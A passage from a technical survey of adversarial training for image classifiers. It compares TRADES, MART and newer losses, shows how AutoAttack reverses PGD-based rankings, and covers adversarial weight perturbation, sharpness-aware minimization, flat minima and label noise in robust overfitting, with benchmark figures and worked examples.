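$$-\log f_y(x) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

The KL divergence is zero when two predictions agree and grows as they differ more. So the cross-entropy term trains the network to label the unaltered image correctly, and the KL term trains it to give the attacked image the same prediction. PGD now changes the image to increase the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the unaltered image.

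The proof covers only two classes, and Zhang and colleagues call the extension to more classes a heuristic. They also showed that the bound is essentially exact for some data, but this does not mean it is close on CIFAR-10. For a network that told handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007.

In an invented example of what β does, two networks classify a photograph of a cat, and the only classes are cat, dog and frog. Network A is confident about the unaltered image but changes its answer under attack, while network B is less confident but its predictions change less under attack.

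| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on the clean image (cat, dog, frog) | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| Prediction on the attacked image | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 |
| Cross-entropy on the clean image | 0.357 | 0.693 |
| KL divergence | 0.208 | 0.006 |
| TRADES loss, β = 1 | 0.565 | 0.700 |
| TRADES loss, β = 6 | 1.608 | 0.732 |

For network A, the cross-entropy is −log 0.70 = 0.357 and the divergence is 0.70 log(0.70/0.40) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.50) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.10) = 0.208. Network A has the lower loss when β = 1, even though the attack makes it predict "dog", but network B has the lower loss when β = 6.

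Real networks respond to β in the same way. On a ResNet-18 with ε = 0.031, almost the same as 8/255, Zhang and colleagues measured 87.0% clean accuracy and 44.7% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD with β = 1. With β = 5 the figures were 81.7% and 50.6%. The exchange gets worse as β rises: going from 3 to 5 cost 2.1 points of clean accuracy and gained only 1.0 point of robust accuracy. (Whether any such cost is unavoidable is a separate question.)

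The TRADES results on a WRN-34-10 were strong evidence for the new loss. With β = 6, the network had 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. With β = 1, TRADES had higher accuracy on both measures, at 88.6% and 49.1%. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attackers saw only the networks' output labels. On average, attackers needed changes 11.4% larger to fool the winning entry than to fool the runner-up.

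### MART and the images a network gets wrong

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that the KL term in TRADES pulls the predictions for the clean and attacked images together whether or not the clean prediction is correct. If the network labels a clean image of a cat as a dog, the term pushes it to label the attacked image as a dog too.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, concentrated on misclassified images. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the experiment behind their method. They trained a network with ten-step PGD, which left 13% of the training images misclassified. They then trained again without attacking those images, and robustness fell drastically. When they instead left an equal number of correctly classified images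 unattacked, robustness fell only slightly. Misclassified images therefore seem to contribute to the network's final robustness far out of proportion to their number.

Their loss, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), is

$$-\log f_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - f_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

where λ is now just a weight. The loss begins with the cross-entropy of plain PGD training. The next term penalizes a high probability for the strongest wrong class on the attacked image. The KL divergence comes from TRADES, but MART multiplies it by $1 - f_y(x)$, the probability that the network gives to wrong classes on the unaltered image.

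This factor weights the divergence for each image. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the factor is 0.05. If the probability is only 0.10, the factor is 0.90, and the same divergence counts 18 times as much. The weight changes smoothly as the network learns because there is no cutoff between right and wrong predictions.

For network A in the example above, the terms on the attacked image add up to −log 0.40 − log(1 − 0.50) = 1.609. The factor is 0.30, so with λ = 6, the value that *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) takes from the original paper, the KL term adds 6 × 0.30 × 0.208 = 0.375. MART penalizes differences between the clean and attacked predictions most heavily on misclassified images, but it also trains the attacked prediction directly toward the correct label, which TRADES does not.

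### AutoAttack reverses the ranking

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* compares the three losses on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-34-10. In the table, CW is PGD with a loss based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. SPSA estimates gradients using only the network's outputs. For each attack, the table gives the robust accuracy of the checkpoint that did best against it.

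| Loss | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 86.07% | 56.10% | 54.19% | 61.40% | 52.60% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 56.33% | 54.20% | 61.10% | 53.08% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.56% | 54.58% | 58.90% | 51.10% |

MART leads TRADES by 2.2 points under twenty-step PGD but trails it by 2.0 under AutoAttack, where it is also behind plain PGD training. SPSA is normally a much weaker attack than PGD, and it leaves the other two networks with about five points more accuracy than PGD does. On the MART network it is almost as effective as PGD, a possible sign of gradient masking.

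The TRADES figure under AutoAttack is identical to RobustBench's figure for Zhang and colleagues' own network, so the paper may have taken it from there. But Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) later got nearly the same results in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, where they trained each method three times with the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They included MAIL, a 2021 method that gives training images different weights in the loss.

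| Loss | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL | 60.49% | 47.11% | 13.38 |
| MART | 58.10% | 51.11% | 6.99 |
| Plain PGD training | 56.32% | 51.92% | 4.40 |
| TRADES | 56.30% | 53.07% | 3.23 |

The four networks rank in exactly the opposite order under AutoAttack and PGD, so the one that looks clearly best under PGD is the least robust under AutoAttack. The standard deviations are at most 0.16 points, so chance does not explain the reversal. Fakorede and colleagues suggest that networks trained on PGD examples can become specialized in resisting PGD. Whatever the cause, a higher PGD score was no evidence of a better loss in this comparison.

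MART did best when Fakorede and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each loss on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.2%, compared with 17.9% for plain PGD training and 16.8% for TRADES. A ranking of losses on CIFAR-10 therefore may not hold on other datasets.

### The same loss with different settings

Networks trained with the same loss can differ widely in robust accuracy, which is evidence against the loss being the main limit. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. The 52.60% in the comparison above comes from the same loss and architecture with a carefully chosen checkpoint, a gain of 8.6 points. Switching to TRADES added another 0.5 points.

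The checkpoint explains only part of the gain. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings behind 21 published methods, which trained for 30 to 300 epochs with batches of 32 to 256 images. The most important difference was in weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Papers set it to 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. When Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with plain PGD training and changed only the weight decay, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.43%, 48.72% and 52.19%, respectively. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points.

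Older comparisons also reflect differences in weight decay. Mądry and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. When Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched the published TRADES result, part of PGD training's strength came from the higher weight decay. They had tested weight decay as a remedy for overfitting and found no benefit, but they tried no value below 0.0005, so they didn't see how much worse the lower values were.

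Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES, which allows a fairer test of the loss itself. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for pairs of networks with the same architecture and weight decay.

| Network | Weight decay | Plain PGD training | TRADES | Gain from TRADES, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% | 2.22 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% | 1.64 |
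| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 49.03% | 51.18% | 2.15 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 53.26% | 54.22% | 0.96 |

TRADES has higher robust accuracy than the baseline in every comparison, so the loss does matter, but the gain is only one to two points. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 adds about three to four points with either loss and barely lowers clean accuracy. At 0.0005, TRADES gains less over the baseline, and its clean accuracy is one to two points lower. This suggests that a new loss can look more valuable than it is when the baseline is poorly tuned.

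Other training settings can also matter more than the choice of loss. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 without adjusting the learning rate cut a WRN-34-10's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.5%. On a ResNet-18, replacing stochastic gradient descent with the Adam optimizer reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 44.0%. Pang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other datasets.

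They also tested a method that stops each training attack early, before the adversarial example becomes too hard. On a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy by three to four points. It lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about two to two and a half points, but under ten-step PGD by less than one point, which made the trade-off look better.

### Newer losses

Many later losses keep the structure of TRADES but change how it compares the predictions for the clean and adversarial images. In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) proved that the KL divergence is equivalent to the sum of a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy in which one prediction serves as the label for the other. Because the KL divergence treats its two inputs differently, the squared-error part drops out of training in some uses. Their improved loss always keeps that part active.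 It also uses information about each class as a whole, so that training treats images of the same class more consistently.

A WRN-34-10 trained with this loss and no extra data has 57.09% robust accuracy and 85.31% clean accuracy on RobustBench, in the copy saved on 2 April 2026. The 2019 TRADES entry for the same architecture has 53.08% robust accuracy. Not all of this four-point difference is due to the loss, since the leaderboard doesn't hold the other settings fixed. TRADES reaches 56.17% when combined with weight perturbation, which doesn't change the form of its loss.

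Two other entries on the page come closer to isolating the effect of the loss, since both are WRN-28-10 networks trained with 20 million synthetic images. The one with the decoupled KL loss scores 67.73%, and the other, from 2023, scores 67.31%. A difference of 0.4 points between single networks could easily come from variation in training.

Fakorede and colleagues add a term that widens the gap between the correct class's probability and the others. It measures how far the wrong classes' probabilities lie from the correct one,

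$$M = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k \big(f_k(x') - f_y(x')\big)^2}{C-1}},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Training increases $M$, but only for attacked images that the network still labels correctly. On the others, a larger $M$ could push the correct class's probability even lower. On a WRN-34-10, the term raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.92% to 53.57% for plain PGD training and from 53.07% to 54.21% for TRADES. The gain for plain PGD training was larger under CW, at 2.5 points. CW also works on the gap between classes, so it probably flatters a network trained to widen it.

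*D2R* (2025) combines the KL divergence with an ordinary squared error between predictions, on the grounds that the divergence responds to subtle changes in probabilities while the squared error captures the overall difference. Cui and colleagues showed that the divergence already contains a squared error, so *D2R* adds a second one with different weights.

In 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* combined new losses with a small added module that can strengthen or weaken a network's internal signals. One loss penalizes the network when the weakened signals give a worse prediction on an attacked image than the strengthened signals. Another pulls the clean and attacked logits together and pushes them away from the logits produced with strengthened signals. The network then uses only the weakened signals to classify images.

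Adding the method to plain PGD training of a ResNet-18 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.1% to 58.7% under twenty-step PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. The gain under AutoAttack was less than a third as large. The baseline was also low, since Pang and colleagues had reached 48.5% under AutoAttack in 2020 with the same architecture and plain PGD training, more than the new losses achieved.

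## The view that unstable weights are the problem: adversarial weight perturbation

With other training settings held fixed, a better loss function gains only a point or two of robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu, Xia and Wang studied the weights instead and found that the robust generalization gap grows as the adversarial loss becomes more sensitive to small changes in them. They designed a training method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), to reduce that sensitivity.

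Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is the height there. The loss stays low around a flat minimum and climbs steeply around a sharp one. The landscape for new images is similar to the one for training images but not identical. If it is slightly shifted, a network at a flat minimum still has a low loss on new images, but a network at a sharp minimum may have a higher one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed this link between flatness and performance on new images for ordinary training in 1994.

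### Plotting the loss around a trained network

To see how sharp a minimum is, Wu and colleagues pick a random direction $d$ in the space of weights, move the network along it by an amount α, and plot the adversarial loss:

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta + \alpha d,\; x_i + \delta_i,\; y_i).$$

A curve that rises steeply on both sides of α = 0 indicates a sharp minimum. Curves for different networks are comparable only if the direction $d$ is scaled. In a network with ReLU units, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. A shift of fixed size would then matter far less in the first layer than in the second. Wu and colleagues therefore scale the part of $d$ for each convolutional filter to match the magnitude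 of that filter's weights.

The maximum inside the sum depends on α, so PGD has to be run on the images again for every shifted network. An adversarial example exploits the weights of the network it was made for and may work poorly on another. Two earlier studies created the adversarial examples once, against the unshifted network, and did not find the expected link between sharpness and generalization.

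Reusing an old attack after the weights change can make the loss landscape look flatter than it is. If a linear classifier has weights 0.3 and −0.1, an attacker can lower its score by 0.4ε by subtracting ε from the first input and adding ε to the second. If the second weight then shifts to +0.1, the same attack lowers the score by only 0.2ε, because adding ε to the second input now raises the score. A new attack that subtracts ε from both inputs lowers the score by 0.4ε, so the old attack shows only half of the possible damage.

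With fresh attacks, flatter landscapes went with smaller robust generalization gaps. Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and its robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. The gap was small and the landscape flat until then, but afterwards the gap widened as the landscape became sharper. When other learning-rate schedules delayed the widening to about epoch 120 or 175, the sharpening also came later. The pattern held for two other architectures, for CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and for ℓ2 attacks. TRADES, MART and early stopping all gave flatter landscapes and narrower gaps than plain PGD training run to the end.

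Early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the narrowest gap of all the methods, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because it cuts learning short. Wu and colleagues concluded that flatness helps only if robust accuracy on the training images is also high.

### How AWP changes a training step

AWP adds a second attack, on the weights, to adversarial training. If $\rho(\theta)$ is the average adversarial loss and $v$ the change to the weights, training solves

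$$\min_\theta \max_{v}\; \rho(\theta + v), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\, \|\theta_l\| \;\text{ for every layer } l .$$

The limit is relative to each layer's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) because layers differ in scale. Each pixel change $\delta_i$ applies to one image, but all the images in a batch share one $v$. With the default settings, a training step runs as follows.

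1. Attack the images in the batch with ten-step PGD, using the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average adversarial loss with respect to the weights. Shift each layer in the direction that raises this loss, as far as the limit allows:

$$v_l = \gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta_l}\rho}{\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\rho\|}.$$

3. At the shifted weights θ + v, compute the gradient again on the same adversarial examples.
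4. Update the weights with this gradient at learning rate η and remove the shift:

$$\theta \leftarrow (\theta + v) - \eta\,\nabla\rho(\theta + v) - v .$$

For example, a layer with only two weights, 6 and 8, has norm 10, so with γ = 0.005 its shift can have a norm of at most 0.05. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.4), which has norm 0.5, the shift is 0.05 × (0.6, −0.8) = (0.03, −0.04), and the network briefly has the weights 6.03 and 7.96. If the gradient there is (0.5, −0.2) and the learning rate is 0.1, the update gives 5.98 and 7.98. Removing the shift leaves 5.95 and 8.02, the same result as applying the gradient from the shifted point directly to the original weights.

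In a real layer the individual shifts are tiny. If 10,000 weights have a combined norm of 10, a typical weight is about 0.1 and moves by about 0.0005. But the shift is chosen to do as much harm as possible. For small γ, the loss at the shifted point is approximately

$$\rho(\theta) + \gamma \sum_l \|\theta_l\|\,\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\rho\| ,$$

so minimizing it also penalizes steep slopes. The same procedure works with TRADES or MART if their losses replace the one used here.

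AWP makes training about 8% slower because it adds one forward and backward pass to the eleven that each training step with ten-step PGD already needs. Taking more steps to find $v$, or alternating more times between perturbing the images and the weights, hardly improved robust accuracy.

### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument based on PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how often a randomized classifier errs on new data. The classifier adds random noise $u$ to its weights before each use. Let $R$ be the robust error on new images and let ρ now count errors on the $n$ training images, so that both lie between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least $1-q$ over the choice of training images,

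$$\operatorname{E}_u[R(\theta+u)] \le \rho(\theta) + \Big\{\operatorname{E}_u[\rho(\theta+u)] - \rho(\theta)\Big\} + 4\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\theta+u\,\|\,P) + \ln\tfrac{2n}{q}\Big)} .$$

The term in braces measures flatness as the average increase in training error when noise is added to the weights. The square root depends on how far the noisy weights are from a reference distribution $P$, here a Gaussian centered on zero. If the noise is proportional to the size of the weights, the square root is constant, so the bound varies only with training error and flatness. The average increase can't exceed the worst-case increase, so a method that reduces the worst case also limits the average.

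This argument motivates AWP but doesn't prove that it works. The last step holds only if the noise stays within the region that AWP searches. For a WRN-28-10, which has 36.5 million weights, noise that small makes the square-root term about 15,000 when γ = 0.005. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. Larger noise reduces the term but takes the weights far outside AWP's region. Even if the upper bound were tight, lowering it wouldn't necessarily lower the actual error. AWP also uses cross-entropy and a single gradient step, neither of which appears in the theorem.

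*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) derives bounds for worst-case changes to the weights rather than random noise. However, its theory covers attacks on a network's weights, not on its input images.

### Results with and without AWP

The table compares PGD training of a PreAct ResNet-18 with and without AWP. Robust accuracy is measured against a twenty-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255 and averaged over five runs. Clean accuracy is for the best checkpoint.

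| Dataset | AWP | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 52.79% | 44.44% | 85.57% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 55.39% | 54.73% | 82.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 27.22% | 20.82% | 56.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 30.71% | 30.28% | 54.19% |
| SVHN | No | 53.36% | 44.49% | 92.18% |
| SVHN | Yes | 59.12% | 55.87% | 93.85% |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy by 10.3 points at the last checkpoint and 2.6 points at the best one. Early stopping alone therefore gives most of the gain over plain training, but it does not raise the peak. With AWP, robust overfitting nearly vanished on the two CIFAR datasets but remained on SVHN, where robust accuracy fell 3.3 points from its peak. AWP also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.6 points.

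AutoAttack confirmed the gains on a WRN-34-10, although they varied with the loss.

| Loss | Clean, without AWP | Clean, with AWP | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 86.07% | 85.57% | 52.60% | 54.04% | 1.44 |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.09 |
| MART | 84.17% | 84.43% | 51.10% | 54.23% | 3.13 |

For TRADES and MART, the gain under AutoAttack is at least as large as under twenty-step PGD (2.9 and 2.1 points), so it doesn't come from resisting PGD alone. The TRADES comparison may somewhat overstate the gain, because the baseline may have had a lower weight decay than the AWP network. Pang and colleagues reached 53.83% using TRADES with the higher weight decay, which would reduce the gain to about 2.3 points. That is still more than TRADES gained over well-tuned PGD training.

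Random shifts of the weights work far worse than AWP's. They noticeably raised a trained network's adversarial loss only when they were as large as the weights themselves (γ = 1), whereas AWP's shifts raised it more at γ = 0.005. With millions of weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one in which the loss rises fastest. Training with random shifts up to γ = 0.3 barely changed robust accuracy. From γ = 0.6, the loss landscape became flatter, but the network could no longer fit its training images and robust test accuracy fell.

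AWP has the same problem when γ is too large. At γ = 0.02 it gave the flattest landscape and the narrowest gap of any setting tested, but robust accuracy dropped on both training and test images. The useful range was about 0.001 to 0.005.

### Flat minima across many methods

Wu and colleagues judged flatness from plots, but Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured it in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in adversarial loss over ten random weight shifts, each up to half of every layer's norm. Their worst-case measure is the largest rise they could find by attacking weights and images together, with weight shifts of at most 0.075% of each layer's norm.

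They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with many methods and settings. The average-case measure had a correlation of 0.85 with adversarial loss on test images, so sharper minima tended to have higher loss. The worst-case measure, which is closer to what AWP minimizes, had a correlation of only 0.54. It depends more on the chosen shift size and is harder to compare across methods.

The table shows some of their networks, with error rates under AutoAttack converted to robust accuracy. Both sharpness measures are for the last checkpoint, and lower values mean a flatter minimum. Entropy-SGD is an update rule designed to find flat minima, and label noise changes some training labels at random.

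| Method | Last checkpoint | With early stopping | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Weight averaging | 40.0% | 47.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 43.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Label noise | 43.8% | 44.5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 | 2.68 |

AWP found a much flatter minimum than plain PGD training by both measures. But Entropy-SGD and label noise found flatter minima than AWP and were less robust, so flatness alone does not ensure robustness. With early stopping, the methods are within four points of each other, and weight averaging scores highest although its last checkpoint has one of the sharpest minima. The scores come from 1,000 test images, so differences of a point mean little. Flatness at the end of training seems to indicate how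 much robustness a network has lost since its best checkpoint more than how robust that checkpoint was.

A correlation also doesn't show that flatness causes better generalization. AWP reduced the robust generalization gap in these experiments from 52.1 to 11.2 points, but about four fifths of that reduction came from lower robust accuracy on the training images, which fell from 89.3% to 56.9%. The rest came from robust test accuracy, which rose by 8.5 points. Perhaps AWP helps because it stops the network from memorizing the training images, and the flat minimum is a by-product.

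### Which images should drive the shift

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, tested AWP on a PreAct ResNet-18 with weight shifts of different sizes. Small shifts raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones lowered it considerably. They concluded that AWP works mainly by suppressing robust overfitting and that resistance to weight changes is not valuable in itself. Withstanding large shifts takes up capacity that the network could have used to withstand attacks on images.

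They then grouped the attacked training images by loss and computed the shift from only some of them. Using only low-loss images eliminated robust overfitting, while using only high-loss images did not prevent it and reduced robustness. In their method, an image contributes to the shift only while its loss is at most 1.7, which means the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 18%. Few images qualify early in training, so the method mostly leaves the weights unshifted then.

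This seems to conflict with the finding of Lee, Lee and colleagues that hard images cause much of the damage from robust overfitting. But the two results may be compatible, because Yu and colleagues remeasure the loss at every step, so a hard image counts as low-loss as soon as the network starts to memorize it.

On the PreAct ResNet-18, the best checkpoint's robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 52.3% with plain training, 55.5% with AWP and 58.6% with the selective version. On a WRN-34-10, the selective version beat AWP by 4.3 points under PGD but by only 0.8 under CW. With TRADES, the gains were 1.3 points under PGD and 2.2 under CW. Choosing the images carefully therefore helps, but probably by less than the PGD figures for plain training suggest.

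### Sharpness-aware minimization

In the same year as AWP, Foret and colleagues introduced a closely related method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), to improve clean accuracy. Like AWP, SAM shifts the weights to raise the loss and computes the training gradient at the shifted weights, but it leaves the images unaltered. If unstable weights were the main cause of low robustness, SAM alone should provide much of the robustness that adversarial training does.

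Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*. They note that the two kinds of change are hard to tell apart in a layer that multiplies its input $x$ by weights $W$. Altering the input gives $W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta$, and altering the weights gives $(W+V)x = Wx + Vx$. Either way, the later layers receive $Wx$ plus a disturbance.

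The table gives their results under AutoAttack for ℓ2 changes of at most 32/255, a quarter of the usual ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Adam optimizer) | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM made the network much more robust without reducing clean accuracy, so stable weights do provide some robustness. But it reached less than half the robust accuracy of adversarial training, even against this weak attack. A simplified model in the same paper suggests why. Its data have one reliable feature that an attacker can't reverse, and many weak features of average strength η that an attacker can. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training multiplies the classifier's relative reliance on the reliable feature by η/(η − ε), while SAM multiplies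 it by about 1 + ⅔ε². With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the factors are 2 and 1.002. Although ε limits changes to the images in adversarial training and to the weights in SAM, SAM clearly needs much larger changes for the same effect.

Theoretical work has also weakened the general case for flat minima. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that, when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), a sharpness-aware method can reach a flat minimum that generalizes worse than the solution found by ordinary gradient descent. It also proves that SAM itself can end at a minimum that isn't flat. These proofs concern unaltered data and much simpler models than image classifiers. For adversarial training, *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) derives a PAC-Bayes bound that follows the weights through training. In their analysis, AWP narrows the gap by reducing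 curvature in the steepest directions, but too strong a penalty interferes with optimization, which agrees with the drop in accuracy at large γ.

### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, measured sharpness at single images, using only the last layer of ordinarily trained networks. If $w$ is that layer's weights, $\phi$ its input and $p_j$ the probability of class $j$, their measure is

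$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

The sum is small whenever the network is confident, whether or not it is right. With two classes, it is 0.5 when each has a probability of 0.5 and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 0.99. As PGD changed an image step by step, sharpness rose to a peak at the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. The finished adversarial examples therefore lay in very flat regions where the network was confidently wrong.

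This shows that a flat loss around an image is no evidence that the network classifies it correctly. It doesn't refute AWP, which flattens the average adversarial loss over a batch of correctly labeled images.

Walter and colleagues also derived a formula for how far an image can change before its loss rises by a given amount. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found that the formula wrongly assumes the loss of every training example has zero gradient at the end of training, when only the average gradient has to be zero. Opazo's counterexample has three identical inputs, two labeled 1 and one labeled 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. There, the three gradients cancel, but none is zero. A 1% change to an input labeled 1 then raised its loss by more than 210 times the formula's limit.

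Another weakness of κ is that it can be made arbitrarily large without changing any prediction, by adding the same numbers to every class's weights in the last layer, which raises all the logits equally. AWP's limit has the same weakness in principle, because it grows with the layer's norm. The effect is probably small in practice. When Opazo examined ten last layers trained on CIFAR-10 features, the part of the weights shared by all classes made up only about 2% of the squared norm.

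How flat the loss looks also depends on the attack. Chao Pan, in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), studied networks that had suddenly lost their robustness when trained with a single-step attack. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to the weights of the collapsed network, and attacked the images again at every point. The training loss under the single-step attack stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69% to 77%. The loss can therefore look flat under a weak attack even when it is steep under a stronger one. AWP normally uses ten-step PGD, which is strong enough to detect this kind of collapse.

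## The view that fixed labels are the problem: self-adaptive training

AWP changes the weights at which training computes its gradient, but not the labels. Plain PGD training uses one-hot labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. It copies each image's label to the attacked versions of that image. Some researchers think many of these copied labels are wrong, and that robust overfitting begins when the network memorizes them.

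### Why a copied label may be wrong

Suppose 80% of people would call a blurry photograph a cat and 20% would call it a dog. An attacker changes it to look less like a cat to the network. If the network relies partly on the same features as people, the photograph also looks a little less like a cat to them, and perhaps only 70% would now call it a cat. Training still pushes the network toward a probability of 1 for "cat".

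*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) uses an example to show how attacks can make fixed labels wrong. It treats the true label of an image as a probability distribution over the classes. In the example, a group of identical training images all certainly belong to one class, and the attack changes each image slightly, lowering the true probability of that class to 0.9. Labels drawn from the new distribution would name another class about a tenth of the time. The training set still gives every image the original class, so about 10% of these labels are wrong.

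More generally, let $\tilde P$ be the distribution of assigned labels for an attacked image and $P$ the distribution of true ones. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.1 in the example. With probability at least $1-q$, a set of $N$ images satisfies

$$\text{share of wrong labels} \;\ge\; \operatorname{E}\,\|\tilde P - P\|_{\mathrm{TV}} - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\log\tfrac{2}{q}} .$$

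For 50,000 images and $q$ = 0.05, the square root is only 0.006, so nearly all of the distance counts as label noise.

Dong, Liu and Shang also derive a lower bound on the distance itself, which grows with ε when ε is small and is larger for ambiguous images. This part of the theory is weaker because it assumes that the probability of the correct class curves upward in every direction around an image. That is impossible where the label is certain, since a probability can't rise above 1.

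CIFAR-10 also has ordinary labeling mistakes. *Soften to Defend* (2024) shows a dog labeled as a cat and argues that such errors make robust overfitting worse. The same paper found that calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, rose quickly on attacked images as adversarial training went on.

The predictions of robust networks seem to be softer than their training labels. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network tended to have low confidence in its wrong predictions, and its predictions changed little under attack. The standard network was often confident even when it was wrong, and attacks changed its predictions drastically.

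### Evidence that networks memorize wrong labels

A network can memorize attacked images with wrong labels. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 after giving every training image a random label. With TRADES, the network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on these labels. Plain PGD training failed to converge, apparently because its gradients change abruptly as the weights move. When they started PGD training with clean images and gradually shifted the loss to attacked ones, the network memorized the random labels too.

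They think the same thing happens with real labels. The network first learns the images whose labels fit well, then memorizes the rest after the learning rate drops. As evidence, they report that robust overfitting disappears when ε is small, as it should if small changes leave the labels correct. They also trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by adversarial loss. The rank correlation was 0.85, so the two networks put about 92% of all pairs of images in the same order. This suggests that the dataset mostly determines which images are hard, but it doesn't show that their labels are wrong. The result for small ε isn't decisive either, since a smaller ε makes the whole problem easier.

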